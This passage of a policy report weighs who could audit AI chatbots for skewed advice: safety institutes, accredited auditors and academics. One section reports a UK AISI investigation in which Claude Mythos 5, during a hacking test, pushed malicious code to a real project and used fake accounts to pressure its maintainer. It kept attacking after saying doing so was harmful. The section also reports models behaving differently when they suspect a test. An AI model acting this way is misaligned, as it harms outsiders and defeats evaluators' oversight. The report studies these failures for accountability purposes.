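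However, that test covered hacking, where the two governments' interests largely coincide. China was not a founding member of the network, and partners who all want faster adoption of AI could all fail to notice advice that favours adoption. Joint testing would guard better against one government's political preferences than against a preference the whole network shares. Publication is the stronger safeguard because it lets outsiders choose different questions, but it fails if an institute stops publishing, as CAISI has.

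### The investigation of Claude Mythos 5

AISI has published one unusually detailed finding about how a model tends to behave. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

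In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation without internet access. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

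After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

This gap, like the mismatch Bo and colleagues found between models' ratings and their bets, is a reason for auditors to watch what a model recommends in realistic cases rather than ask it whether it is impartial. The edited summaries work on the same principle as the swapped job titles in the Bar-Ilan study.

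Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the problem went beyond one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, three of them newer Anthropic models, did so in at most 1%.

It is hard to tell whether those newer models are really safer. They voiced suspicion that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra posed a different problem, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better training.

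Anthropic cooperated throughout. In August it said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing AI agents safely, and that it looked forward to working with AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Later that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced an in-depth analysis. In October it published its own assessment on the same day AISI published its investigation. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

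AISI thus published a damaging finding about a company whose cooperation it needs, which is good evidence of independence. It was also investigating a failure of its own testing, since it had chosen to leave internet access on. It shared the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for independent review. But AISI started this work because a security test went wrong. A lean in careers advice produces no such incident, so an institute would have to decide to look for the lean.

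### Advice on military escalation

The institutes are better suited to auditing advice on military escalation than any other kind, because it falls within a security remit. AI Now, a research institute critical of military uses of AI, says AISI already partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

A government can also use its own nuclear doctrine as the reference point that Jensen and colleagues' benchmark lacked. Officials with security clearance know that doctrine, including the secret parts. They could write scenarios from it, mark which responses it supports and count how often a model recommends something more aggressive. Academics and consumer agencies would struggle to run that test. They may not even have access to the right model, since armed forces could use versions that the public never sees.

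The institute's lack of legal power matters less here too, because the government is the customer. If a model escalates too readily, the defence ministry can refuse to use it or demand changes before it signs a contract.

The ministry would probably classify the results, so outsiders could not check the method or find out whether anyone had acted on a bad score. Officials who wanted to use a model might also test it too leniently. A legislative committee with access to classified material could reduce that risk by reviewing the tests, and the institute could publish a separate version based on invented countries.

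### After an institute publishes

AISI's finding on Mythos 5 created no duty for Anthropic under British law. The responses were voluntary or political. Anthropic published its own analysis, AISI changed how it runs cyber tests, and Narayan reported to Parliament on the summer's incidents. In November, the Commons committee called for new legislation. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when an institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, as AISI and Anthropic do about the newer Claude models.

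An attempt to hack a real person draws attention from ministers and journalists. A finding that chatbots overestimate pay for AI jobs by several percentage points would draw far less, and a developer could ignore it with little consequence. Publishing many such findings might also strain the relationships that AISI depends on for access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, already describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

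An institute's finding would bind a developer only if another body attached a consequence to it. The EU AI Office or a consumer-protection agency could use the finding as evidence in its own proceedings. Government buyers could also act on it. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. If those evaluations covered leans, an agency could reject a model that failed, but the public could still use it.

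## Could accredited private auditors run them?

Private auditors are not limited to a security remit, and a firm that sold tests of AI advice would have a commercial reason to repeat them at every release. Britain already had more than 524 companies in the related business of AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems deserve trust, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Independent third parties made up only a fairly small share of that market. The main doubt about such auditors is that the company under audit usually pays them.

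### How accreditation works

An accreditation body checks the auditors who examine companies. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, UKAS would assess whether an AI assurance firm is competent, impartial and consistent. If a firm's work falls below the standard, UKAS can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It would judge those firms against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a separate standard for certifiers of management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks. It doesn't measure what the company's chatbot recommends, so a developer could hold one even if its model overestimated the pay for AI jobs.

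The rules for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) would suit a recurring audit better. Accreditation bodies approve a laboratory for particular test methods, such as measuring lead in water, and check that it gets consistent results. An auditor could likewise seek approval for one test of salary advice. But approval requires a published method, and no standards body has issued one for measuring leans.

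The nearest existing document is probably ISO 24027. According to ISMS.online, a compliance software company, the British government sees it as a possible basis for certifying bias audits. ISO 24027 defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. "Objects" could include career options, but most of the document's measures compare groups of people, and it sets no acceptable level of bias.

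The British government wants to start with professional certification for individual auditors and treats accrediting firms as a longer-term goal, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private audits of leading AI developers. It defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep, secure access to non-public information, which could include model internals, training processes and staff interviews.

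The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors use more non-public information and assess the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

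A test for leans could begin near the bottom of this scale, because the question is how a particular product answers. A developer could still, in principle, recognise an auditor's accounts and serve them a more balanced model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. An auditor who also tested from anonymous consumer accounts would be partly protected against this without level 4 access.

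It is less clear whether the plan covers leans. Two of its four risk categories, deliberate misuse and information security, have little to do with them. The third, unintended behaviour, includes errors that harm users because a system performs unreliably, and consistently wrong salary estimates would fit that description. The examples given for the fourth, emergent social phenomena, are addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Millions of people receiving the same skewed careers advice might also count, but this is an inference. A developer could object that careers advice has nothing to do with safety or security, and the definition of an audit would give some support to that objection.

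The plan otherwise suits recurring audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models change. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, new releases to prompt fresh reviews, and automated tests to monitor fast-changing parts such as API behaviour. A fixed set of advice questions could be one of those tests.

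Strict independence terms would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An accreditation programme would offer specialty endorsements, which could presumably include one for advice. An "auditor of auditors" would sit above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

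Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI risks, which would gain business if the plan succeeded. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources on whether private auditing works, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

### Dividing the work with public bodies

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing audit regimes, mostly in the United States. It finds that public bodies do more of the auditing when information is sensitive, compliance is expensive to verify, risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies only judge the auditors.

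Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

By this logic, private firms could do most of an audit of ordinary advice. The information is not sensitive, since any customer can ask a chatbot about salaries, and asking a few thousand questions costs little. The uncertainty about harm favors public auditors, though, because nobody has measured how many decisions an advisor's lean changes. On almost every criterion, audits of advice on military escalation would belong with public bodies.

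However, the three stages of an audit need separate treatment. Collecting answers about careers is routine work. Designing the test requires choosing a reference point, and judging the results requires deciding how large a lean is acceptable. Developers would contest both choices, and a private auditor who depended on them for business would be under pressure to choose in their favor. A public body could therefore approve the test and the limit, and leave private firms to run the test.

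Stein and colleagues describe how nine regimes divide responsibilities, but they did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. An arrangement that is common among them is therefore not necessarily a good one.

### The EU's criteria for evaluators

The European Union is closer than Britain to deciding who is fit to test an advanced model. Developers can use its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, developers that have signed the code must have independent external evaluators test the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

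A developer can skip the external test only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. A shortage of qualified auditors could therefore excuse a developer from the test.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and reported on the discussion in October. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the subject they test, have the skills to test it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence,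 and the Office describes its views as open to revision.

Unlike accreditation, a score does not by itself give an evaluator a status that someone can withdraw. But if the AI Office discounted tests by low-scoring evaluators, developers would have a reason to avoid those evaluators, and the effect could be similar. The scores would cover evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded experts whom the Commission itself may appoint.

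The criteria are also built around systemic risks. An evaluator with a high score for testing cyberattack skills might know nothing about labour statistics, so a score for auditing advice would need its own measure of expertise. Whether a lean could count as a systemic risk is a separate legal question.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers let outside evaluators into their offices without waiting for an accreditation scheme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish, but it can require redactions.

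In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing but couldn't check it.

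The same terms did allow public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redactions would do less damage to an audit of advice. The evidence would consist mainly of questions and answers that any customer could reproduce, and a chatbot's salary estimates would hardly help a competitor build a better model. An embedded evaluator could also find out why the lean arises, which outsiders cannot do. For instance, it could compare versions of the model from before and after a stage of training and test the causes that Trabelsi and colleagues only suggested. The findings on causes might well be redacted.

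OpenAI accepted Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

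Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to describe its working conditions publicly, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, and it has used that right. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could leave it without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

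None of these assignments is about everyday advice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest. It describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. If OpenAI had a test for leans, a review like this could establish whether it was any good. But six weeks or four months is too short for a recurring audit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

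### Conflicts of interest among evaluators

Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

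The fee may not be the biggest problem. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year for a company with annual revenue of around $70 billion. A small non-profit that relied on one developer for half its income would be far more exposed.

Accenture has a different conflict of interest, which matters particularly for audits of leans. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when a chatbot recommends automation too readily. Accenture might test for cyberattack skills with complete integrity and still be the wrong firm to judge whether advice leans toward AI. Many large consulting and accounting firms would have the same conflict.

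Existing rules sometimes miss these conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, has written an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who recently left the developer or have a job offer from it. He reports that one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

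He also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from financially controlling the auditor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The standard also includes a general duty to disclose conflicts, which partly answers Bak-Coleman's criticism. But readers would still have to work out how far a disclosed conflict affected the result, whereas an accreditation body could bar the auditor from that job.

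### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator already certified the auditors, so the experiment tested an accredited profession, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

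The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and 473 factories took part. Roughly half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, which are known as back-checks.
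- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The more honest audits also led factories to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions varied), with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

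The experiment cannot show which of the changes produced the result, because the researchers introduced them together. Factories also knew that the regulator could punish serious violators. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a lean would have less reason to respond to an honest report. Auditors may also find it easier to produce false readings for a chimney, which few outsiders can measure, than for a chatbot that anyone can question.

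Gujarat shows that certifying auditors does not keep them honest when their clients choose and pay them. An auditor of AI advice could get a milder result without faking any answers. Words such as "best" in a question can draw more AI recommendations, so the auditor could leave them out.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried mandatory audits of one kind of AI advice. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used.

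The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law gives auditors a common calculation, which tests of how AI advisors lean still lack. But it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city doesn't accredit auditors either. Its rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

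In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers did not have to publish an audit if they judged that their software played only a minor part in decisions.

Enforcement was weak as well. In a 2025 audit of the city's consumer agency, the New York State Comptroller found that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

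An audit law for AI advisors could avoid the first problem by naming the products it covers, such as every chatbot with more than a certain number of users. It could also require the auditor to publish the result, so that the developer could not withhold it. The lack of a minimum ratio is harder to fix, because someone must decide how large a lean is too large.

### Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks

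The Gujarat reforms would be easier to apply to audits of AI advice than to most other audits. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their number of users, and a public body could pick an auditor at random and pay it a fixed fee from the fund. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public budgets and industry fees, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the audited company. Anthropic has said it prefers pooled funding, so objecting would be awkward for the company.

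Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified auditors to choose from. After excluding those with ties to the developer or its competitors, the public body might have only a handful left. Developers may also refuse to show trade secrets to an auditor they did not choose, but this matters little for a black-box test, which requires hardly any confidential information. The pool for such a test could also be wider, because a university statistics department could run it without experience of hacking or weapons.

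Back-checks are the cheapest of the three. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot includes AI in 60% of its career lists, while the true share is 75%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, the number of independent answers needed to expose the gap is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150

A back-checker could collect 150 answers in three hours at the pace Wang and colleagues used for chatbot websites. The back-checker would have to ask the auditor's questions soon after the audit, before the developer updated the model. Smaller distortions would take more work to detect, and no back-check would reveal that the auditor had chosen convenient questions. To prevent that, someone other than the auditor would have to set the test in advance.

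### Insurance and licensed verifiers

Insurers could, in theory, solve the payment problem another way. An insurer that covers a developer has to pay claims when things go wrong, so relying on a lenient auditor would lose it money. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Insurers would then have more reason to demand good audits.

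This works for harms that lead to claims. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the company knows and can sue. Someone who chose the wrong degree because a chatbot overrated AI careers will probably never find out, and would struggle to prove that the advice caused the loss. Insurers will receive few such claims, so they have little reason to pay for tests. A careers service or financial adviser that passes on a chatbot's recommendations to paying clients might be an exception, because those clients know who to blame.

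*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private verification organisations to take over part of the regulator's role in overseeing AI companies. The government would set the outcomes these organisations must achieve and could withdraw a licence if they failed. The organisations would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how such oversight works.

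Competition could produce better tests than a slow official standard, but it could also reward the verifiers that ask least of their clients. Developers may also have little incentive to take part. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. A developer that expects no lawsuits over careers advice would gain nothing from that defence, so it would have no reason to pay a verifier to test for leans.

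### A standard for lean

Before an accreditation body could accredit auditors of AI advice, someone would have to write down what the auditors should test for. A workable standard would start with salary estimates. It would specify which product and settings auditors test, and how they match the jobs, word the questions and control for the effects of rewording.

The standard would then need a limit. For example, it could fail a model if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 3 percentage points. A model with the average result from the Bar-Ilan salary test would fail, since that interval began at 6.24 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 4.59 points, would fail only if the auditor had asked it enough questions to get a narrow interval. A small sample would favor the developer, so the standard would also have to set the sample size.

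The 3-point limit is arbitrary, and any real limit would be partly a political choice about how much error the public should accept. Developers and people who use the advice, such as students and careers services, should both have a say in setting it. No limit is defensible yet for open-ended recommendations, so accredited auditors could report changes between versions but not pass or fail anyone.

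The accreditation body would also need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than AEF-1's, covering recent jobs and job offers, stakes held by competitors and, for this subject in particular, income from selling AI adoption. The body would need money for back-checks and the willingness to withdraw accreditation from a firm that failed them.

Auditors will not pay for all this unless they expect customers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but a developer has no comparable reason to buy a test of its careers advice. Until a law, a regulator or a large buyer requires such tests, people who don't need paying clients are the most likely to run them.

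## Could academic researchers with API access run these audits?

Academic researchers already run such audits, but they rarely repeat them. Three people at Bar-Ilan University produced the salary finding from public wage records and a few thousand questions per model. No developer chose their questions. They published their exact prompts, so a developer that disputes the result can run the test itself.

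Universities also employ labour economists and statisticians, who can defend a choice of reference point better than a hacking specialist. Academics can usually publish without anyone's consent, so they can study a lean that a government would rather ignore, such as one that encourages people to adopt AI.

Repeating a well-built test takes little work. Gillani and Baig wrote theirs so that one command runs the fixed set of doctor lists on a new model, and the program can resume after an interruption.

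### The cost of one round

Developers charge API users by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an auditor collects 3,750 answers per model version, as in the earlier sample-size example. Suppose also that each question takes 200 tokens and each answer 300, enough for five careers with a short reason for each. One round then uses:

input: 3,750 × 200 = 0.75 million tokens

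output: 3,750 × 300 = 1.125 million tokens

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the bill would be:

0.75 × $8 + 1.125 × $40 = $51

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 and $50, and OpenAI's rate card lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10.

Reasoning raises the cost because developers bill it as output. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a round needs another 7.5 million output tokens.

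| Model | Little or no reasoning | 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $51 | $351 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $64 | $439 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $13 | $88 |

Testing all three models both ways would cost about $1,000, or $2,000 if the auditor asked every question twice to measure noise. Staff would cost far more. If two employees cost $300,000 a year, a $2,000 round every month would add only 8%. A university could therefore pay for the testing itself instead of accepting free credits from a developer, which would give critics a reason to doubt the university's independence.

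### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The API is meant for automated use, so a few thousand questions about salaries should cause no trouble. Developers are stricter about their consumer products, which an auditor also has to test. OpenAI's consumer terms have barred users from extracting ChatGPT's answers automatically, and Anthropic's have barred bots and scripts from its consumer apps unless Anthropic permits them. Researchers such as Wang and colleagues have tested consumer products, but a cautious university lawyer could object to a project that tests them by script every month. Asking by hand avoids the problem, but at one question a minute, 3,750 questions would take more than 60 hours.

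A developer can also suspend an account. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. Questions about careers are less likely to provoke a ban, but thousands of almost identical prompts could look like an attempt to copy the model, which developers also forbid. A suspension halfway through a round would spoil the comparison.

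Some researchers cannot get API access. Gillani and Baig had no API access to the most advanced models when they collected their data, so they ran their small pilot on four Claude models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tool added its own instructions to every prompt, and they could not control the randomness of the answers. They kept these results out of their main analysis but used them to forecast each model's choices on all 3,024 lists. They archived the forecasts to be checked later against a proper API run. If the forecasts prove accurate, auditors could use 50 questions to decide which new models need a full test.

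### Proposals for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbour to researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Several developers already protected researchers who reported security flaws, but those policies did not clearly cover research on bias or poor advice.

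Developers can object that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers. That is a serious concern for tests that try to extract instructions for making weapons, and independent vetting is meant to address it. The concern hardly applies to an audit of salary estimates, which reveals nothing dangerous.

The proposal has only partly succeeded. In October 2024, US copyright officials rejected a related request for a copyright exemption covering research on generative AI. They reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

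Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where one speaker, Chowdhury, called for more legal protection for outside evaluators. She thought the AI field could learn from software security, where such protections exist, but warned that harms from AI are harder to identify precisely because the systems are probabilistic.

### Free access under Measure 3.5

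The EU's Code of Practice includes much of what the letter asked for, although only for evaluators whom developers select. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model's release. It applies to developers that have signed the code's safety and security chapter, and only to their systemic-risk models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the process works like this:

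1. The developer publishes criteria for judging applications from evaluators.
2. It selects an "adequate number" of them. Each must be independent of the developer.
3. It gives them free access to the most capable version on the market, to that version's reasoning traces if available, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. It can do this through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by letting anyone download the model. It may set different criteria and admit different numbers of evaluators for each type of access.
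4. The evaluators run their tests. The developer may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on the questions or answers without permission.
5. The evaluators report what they found and publish it. The developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. It can take longer only in exceptional cases, for instance if disclosure would materially increase the risk.

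The developer also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for the tests or their publication. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data
- do not knowingly use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
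- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure

An audit of careers advice would easily meet all of these conditions. The ban on training would especially help a recurring audit, because academics could reuse secret questions with less fear that the next model had been trained on them.

However, every part of the measure refers to a systemic risk. An academic who wants free access to test careers advice would have to connect any lean in that advice to such a risk, and it is legally uncertain whether they could.

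As with the code's external tests, a model is exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To claim this exemption, a developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and risk-related capability, apart from negligible increases. There must also be no other known reason to think the risk has materially increased.

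Developers release flagship models because they are more capable, so a new one will rarely qualify for the exemption. A smaller, cheaper model could qualify, and many people may get their everyday advice from one. A stronger lean in its advice would end the exemption only if it materially increased the systemic risk.

Another weakness is that the developer can select its evaluators. OpenAI endorsed the code, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the code, contains no selection criteria. The framework also does not commit OpenAI to seeking outside input, stating only that it "may solicit" it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions outside experts in the company's Red Teaming Network but gives no criteria either, so an academic who wanted to apply could not learn from either document what OpenAI was looking for.

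The European Commission could make the selection of reviewers less dependent on developers. The Commission says its Network of Evaluators consists of people and organisations that attended its workshops in December 2024 or April 2025 and agreed to join. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* that the network might supply a shortlist of qualified reviewers. If developers had to choose from such a list, they would find it harder to exclude a capable critic.

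### Data from ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

An API shows how a model answers, but not what the public asks, which hidden instructions shape the consumer product or what the product remembers about each user. An auditor using the API can also misidentify the model that answered. Anthropic diverts many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, but API customers have to configure this themselves. A question about careers in cybersecurity might trigger the switch, so an auditor should record which model gave each answer.

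The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, could fill some of these gaps by giving researchers access to company data. The law's strictest rules reached an AI chatbot for the first time on 31 August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of designated Very Large Online Search Engines (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The new duties start in January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

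It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159 million are users of its search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but consider the question open. This uncertainty directly affects audits of careers advice, because the Bar-Ilan study tested models without web search, and the designation covers answers of that kind least clearly.

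Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). One lets researchers obtain whatever is publicly accessible on the service if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. They need not belong to a university, so non-profit groups can apply. But an answer in a private chat may not count as publicly accessible, which would make this route much less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network.

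To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The coordinator in the company's home country, presumably Ireland for OpenAI, decides on the application. Within 80 working days (nearly four months), it normally either sends the company a formal request or explains to the researchers why it cannot.

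OpenAI could ask for changes to the request. Commercial concerns would not automatically justify a refusal, but the coordinator might respond to them by adding security conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment.

Researchers could usefully request a sample of anonymised careers questions, with ChatGPT's answers and the model version that produced each one. They could then estimate how many people receive advice with a lean, which they cannot do with API tests.

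The study would have to concern one of the systemic risks listed in the DSA, which include harm to "a high level of consumer protection". Consistently skewed advice to millions of consumers could plausibly count as such harm, but this is an inference, and no coordinator is known to have ruled on it.

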